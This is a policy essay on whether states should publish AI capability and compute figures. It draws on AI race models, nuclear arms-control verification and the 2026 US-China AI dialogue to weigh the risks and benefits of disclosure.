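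A third benefit would be a baseline for negotiations, because governments cannot agree to limit something without knowing roughly how much of it each has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down together but can see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. If the same holds for states, a figure would have to cover unreleased systems and come out quickly. An annual total published ten months late, like the September 2023 warhead count, would be little help.

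The nuclear record is discouraging here too. In 2010 American officials hoped that publishing the stockpile total would help make possible a treaty covering all warheads, but sixteen years later no such treaty exists.

### The case against

If published figures showed a state that it was behind, it might take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind and less often when they were ahead. They also tended to choose it after their opponent had.

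This evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from exploratory analyses, and individuals playing a game differ greatly from a government with advisers and a budget. It also doesn't show whether publication would make states safer overall, since the same figure could make the leader more careful and the laggard less so. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of technology races between states, finds that a laggard will not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

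Publishing figures that show a lead could also encourage theft. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and a thief who copies them has the model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that less ambitious operations than stealing weights could still erase much of a developer's lead. Publishing a compute total would probably add little to this danger, because rivals already know which companies are worth spying on. Publishing a high test score for an unreleased model is riskier because it confirms that there is something new to steal.

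A government could publish only the test results that suit it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind American models, depending on who chose the tests. Committing to the tests in advance, as CAISI did, prevents some of this, but officials can still decide which evaluations to release.

Finally, a true figure could falsely reassure other governments if it left out secret programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes this problem in nuclear inspections. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities, and international inspectors check the declarations. Early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite being inspected. Those inspectors had a legal right to visit declared sites, but publishing an AI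 figure voluntarily would not give anyone that right.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

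| Outcome | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's AI works | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 | 0 |

When enmity (*e*) is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that capability affects the result much more than cutting corners does.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know.

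Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, so each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The expected loss is ε/2, because the extra risk matters in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(2*e*). If µ is at least 2*e*, both teams choose full safety.

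If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones.

If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the other team has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from winning is then less than *s* − Δ, while its payoff from losing is (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at full safety if the gap is at least *e*.

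In an example with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent risk. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team lowers its safety level to 0.1 because the gap is only 0.1, and the risk is 90 percent.

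If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead, the stronger team still takes a 25 percent risk when it knows only its own capability, because its rival might be close behind. If both capabilities are public, it can see that it is 1.1 ahead and choose full safety. Publication therefore raises the risk from 25 to 90 percent in the close race but removes it in this one.

Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities gives the following risks, calculated from the paper's formulas.

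| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 0 percent | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |

The last two columns matter most for a government deciding whether to publish, since it presumably already knows something about its own programme. When µ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk with private knowledge falls to a quarter of its earlier value, while the risk with public knowledge falls by only a little under half. With private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas with public knowledge the two teams only have to be close in capability.

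Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The last row shows that this is too strong, and they acknowledge later in the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low.

### When public knowledge is safer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but add luck. If a state's capability minus its safety is *k*, and its rival's is *k*′, the state wins with probability

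1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k* − *k*′)))

The number *m* measures how strongly performance determines who wins the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead has about a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and 88 percent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the model approaches the earlier one.

Making capabilities public has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In a race with a lot of luck, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly safe and the first effect is stronger. In a decisive race, a tiny advantage determines the winner, so the second effect is stronger. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private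 knowledge if *m* is below 6 and more dangerous if *m* is above 6.

The threshold of 6 applies only to that example. The harm from public knowledge in a decisive race also varies widely. The earlier model's formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5 percent with the example's values for µ and enmity, whether knowledge is public or private. But with µ at 4 and enmity at 1, public knowledge nearly triples the risk.

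The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. They differ mainly on whether a small lead guarantees victory. Both assume that capabilities are fixed from the start, that a disaster hurts everyone equally, and that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a version without the last assumption, in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. The race then becomes more dangerous whatever the states know, because each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

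Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The paper suggests that states probably believe a race is decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about the main technical questions. In 2023 the same researchers warned governments not to give in to hype about human-level AI, which they said experts thought was still decades away. But a government that believes the hype will cut corners on safety whether or not the hype is true.

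The size of the gap also matters. After the US-China summit in September 2026, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If he is right, and if both governments think the race is decisive, publishing official figures that confirm the gap could be dangerous. Neither paper applies its model to the current US-China competition, so this conclusion is an inference.

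### How far the models apply to a published number

In both models, public knowledge means that each side knows the other's true capability. A rival learns much less from a voluntary figure that nobody can check. If the rival doesn't believe the figure, the race stays close to the case where capabilities are private, without the calming or provoking effects of public knowledge.

The models also treat what states know as given, although governments choose what to publish. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. A state far ahead might publish to discourage its rivals, as the Soviet Union tried to do by claiming a lead it did not have, while a state that is behind might prefer to say nothing.

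Their historical example of a public race between close rivals is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own programme a low priority. After the launch, it hurried and put up a satellite less than four months later. A government that published a benchmark score would be asking for more trust than the Soviet Union did, because anyone who doubted Sputnik could track it across the sky.

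They cite the NPT as an example of safe public knowledge, saying that most nuclear powers' stockpiles are public, so states without weapons can see that racing would be futile. But six of the nine nuclear-armed states have never published a total. States without nuclear weapons did know that they were far behind, but they hardly needed a warhead count to know it. The example is better evidence that a wide gap discourages racing than that publishing totals discourages it.

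Neither model is a good guide to compute figures. Compute is only one part of capability, and a state with fewer chips might have better methods or be willing to take more risks. A rival that learned an official compute total would still be unsure how far ahead or behind it was.

### Declarations and verification

Research on AI agreements mostly deals with declarations that a treaty requires and inspectors check. Baker finds that such reports are useful even when they are false, because a government that must report in detail has to tell a more detailed lie and may contradict itself. Syria, for example, told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that inspectors concluded was very likely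 a secret reactor.

Baker also explains why a bare total is the hardest kind of declaration to disprove. If Russia reported the number of missiles at each base, an inspection of one base could disprove the report, but to disprove a national total alone, another government would need to know about many of Russia's bases.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a government declares 100 exaflops across ten data centres but really has 150 spread evenly across them. A rival would have to measure seven of the ten to show that the total was more than 100. If the government had declared 10 exaflops for each site, the rival would need to measure only one to show that the declaration was false.

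Baker is cautiously optimistic about checking AI treaties, at least those limiting AI training that uses large numbers of specialised chips. In Baker's view, the problems would become manageable by nuclear standards if researchers first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data or software, and governments first set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also started small and expanded. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

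Objections about secrecy may also be easier to overcome than they seem. A treaty might require governments to disclose where their data centres are. Nearly all states have agreed to do this for their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even did it for their nuclear weapon bases.

Publishing a voluntary total could be an early step towards an inspected system if the government explained its counting rule and kept records for each site that inspectors could later check. Baker does not discuss voluntary totals, so this is an inference from how nuclear inspections grew. The US stockpile total has not led to anything similar.

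*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful, noting that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, while there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Methods for looking inside AI models cannot yet give conclusive evidence that experts would accept. This is a bigger problem for capability claims than for compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power use. A government that wants to publish something others could one day verify would do better to start with compute, even though test results are a better guide to danger.

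### What governments have proposed

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have proposed exchanging or publishing AI capability figures. It is less clear whether any other government has. Britain and the United States voluntarily publish some results of their own tests of AI models, but not as part of an exchange.

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's Foreign Ministry described it as a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left open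 which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is different from sharing results, but it might make later figures more useful, because two governments that test in the same way can compare their scores.

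Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions capability figures.

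Incident reports are the most likely source of a first shared number. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Once those systems existed, each government would have a count it could publish. Triolo also thought that how long the channel for sharing reports lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

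Compute figures look less likely to be published. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington introduced rules that limit the remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported that China objected. If fear of sanctions was one reason China withdrew its best supercomputers from the TOP500, the new rules give it another reason to keep its national total secret.
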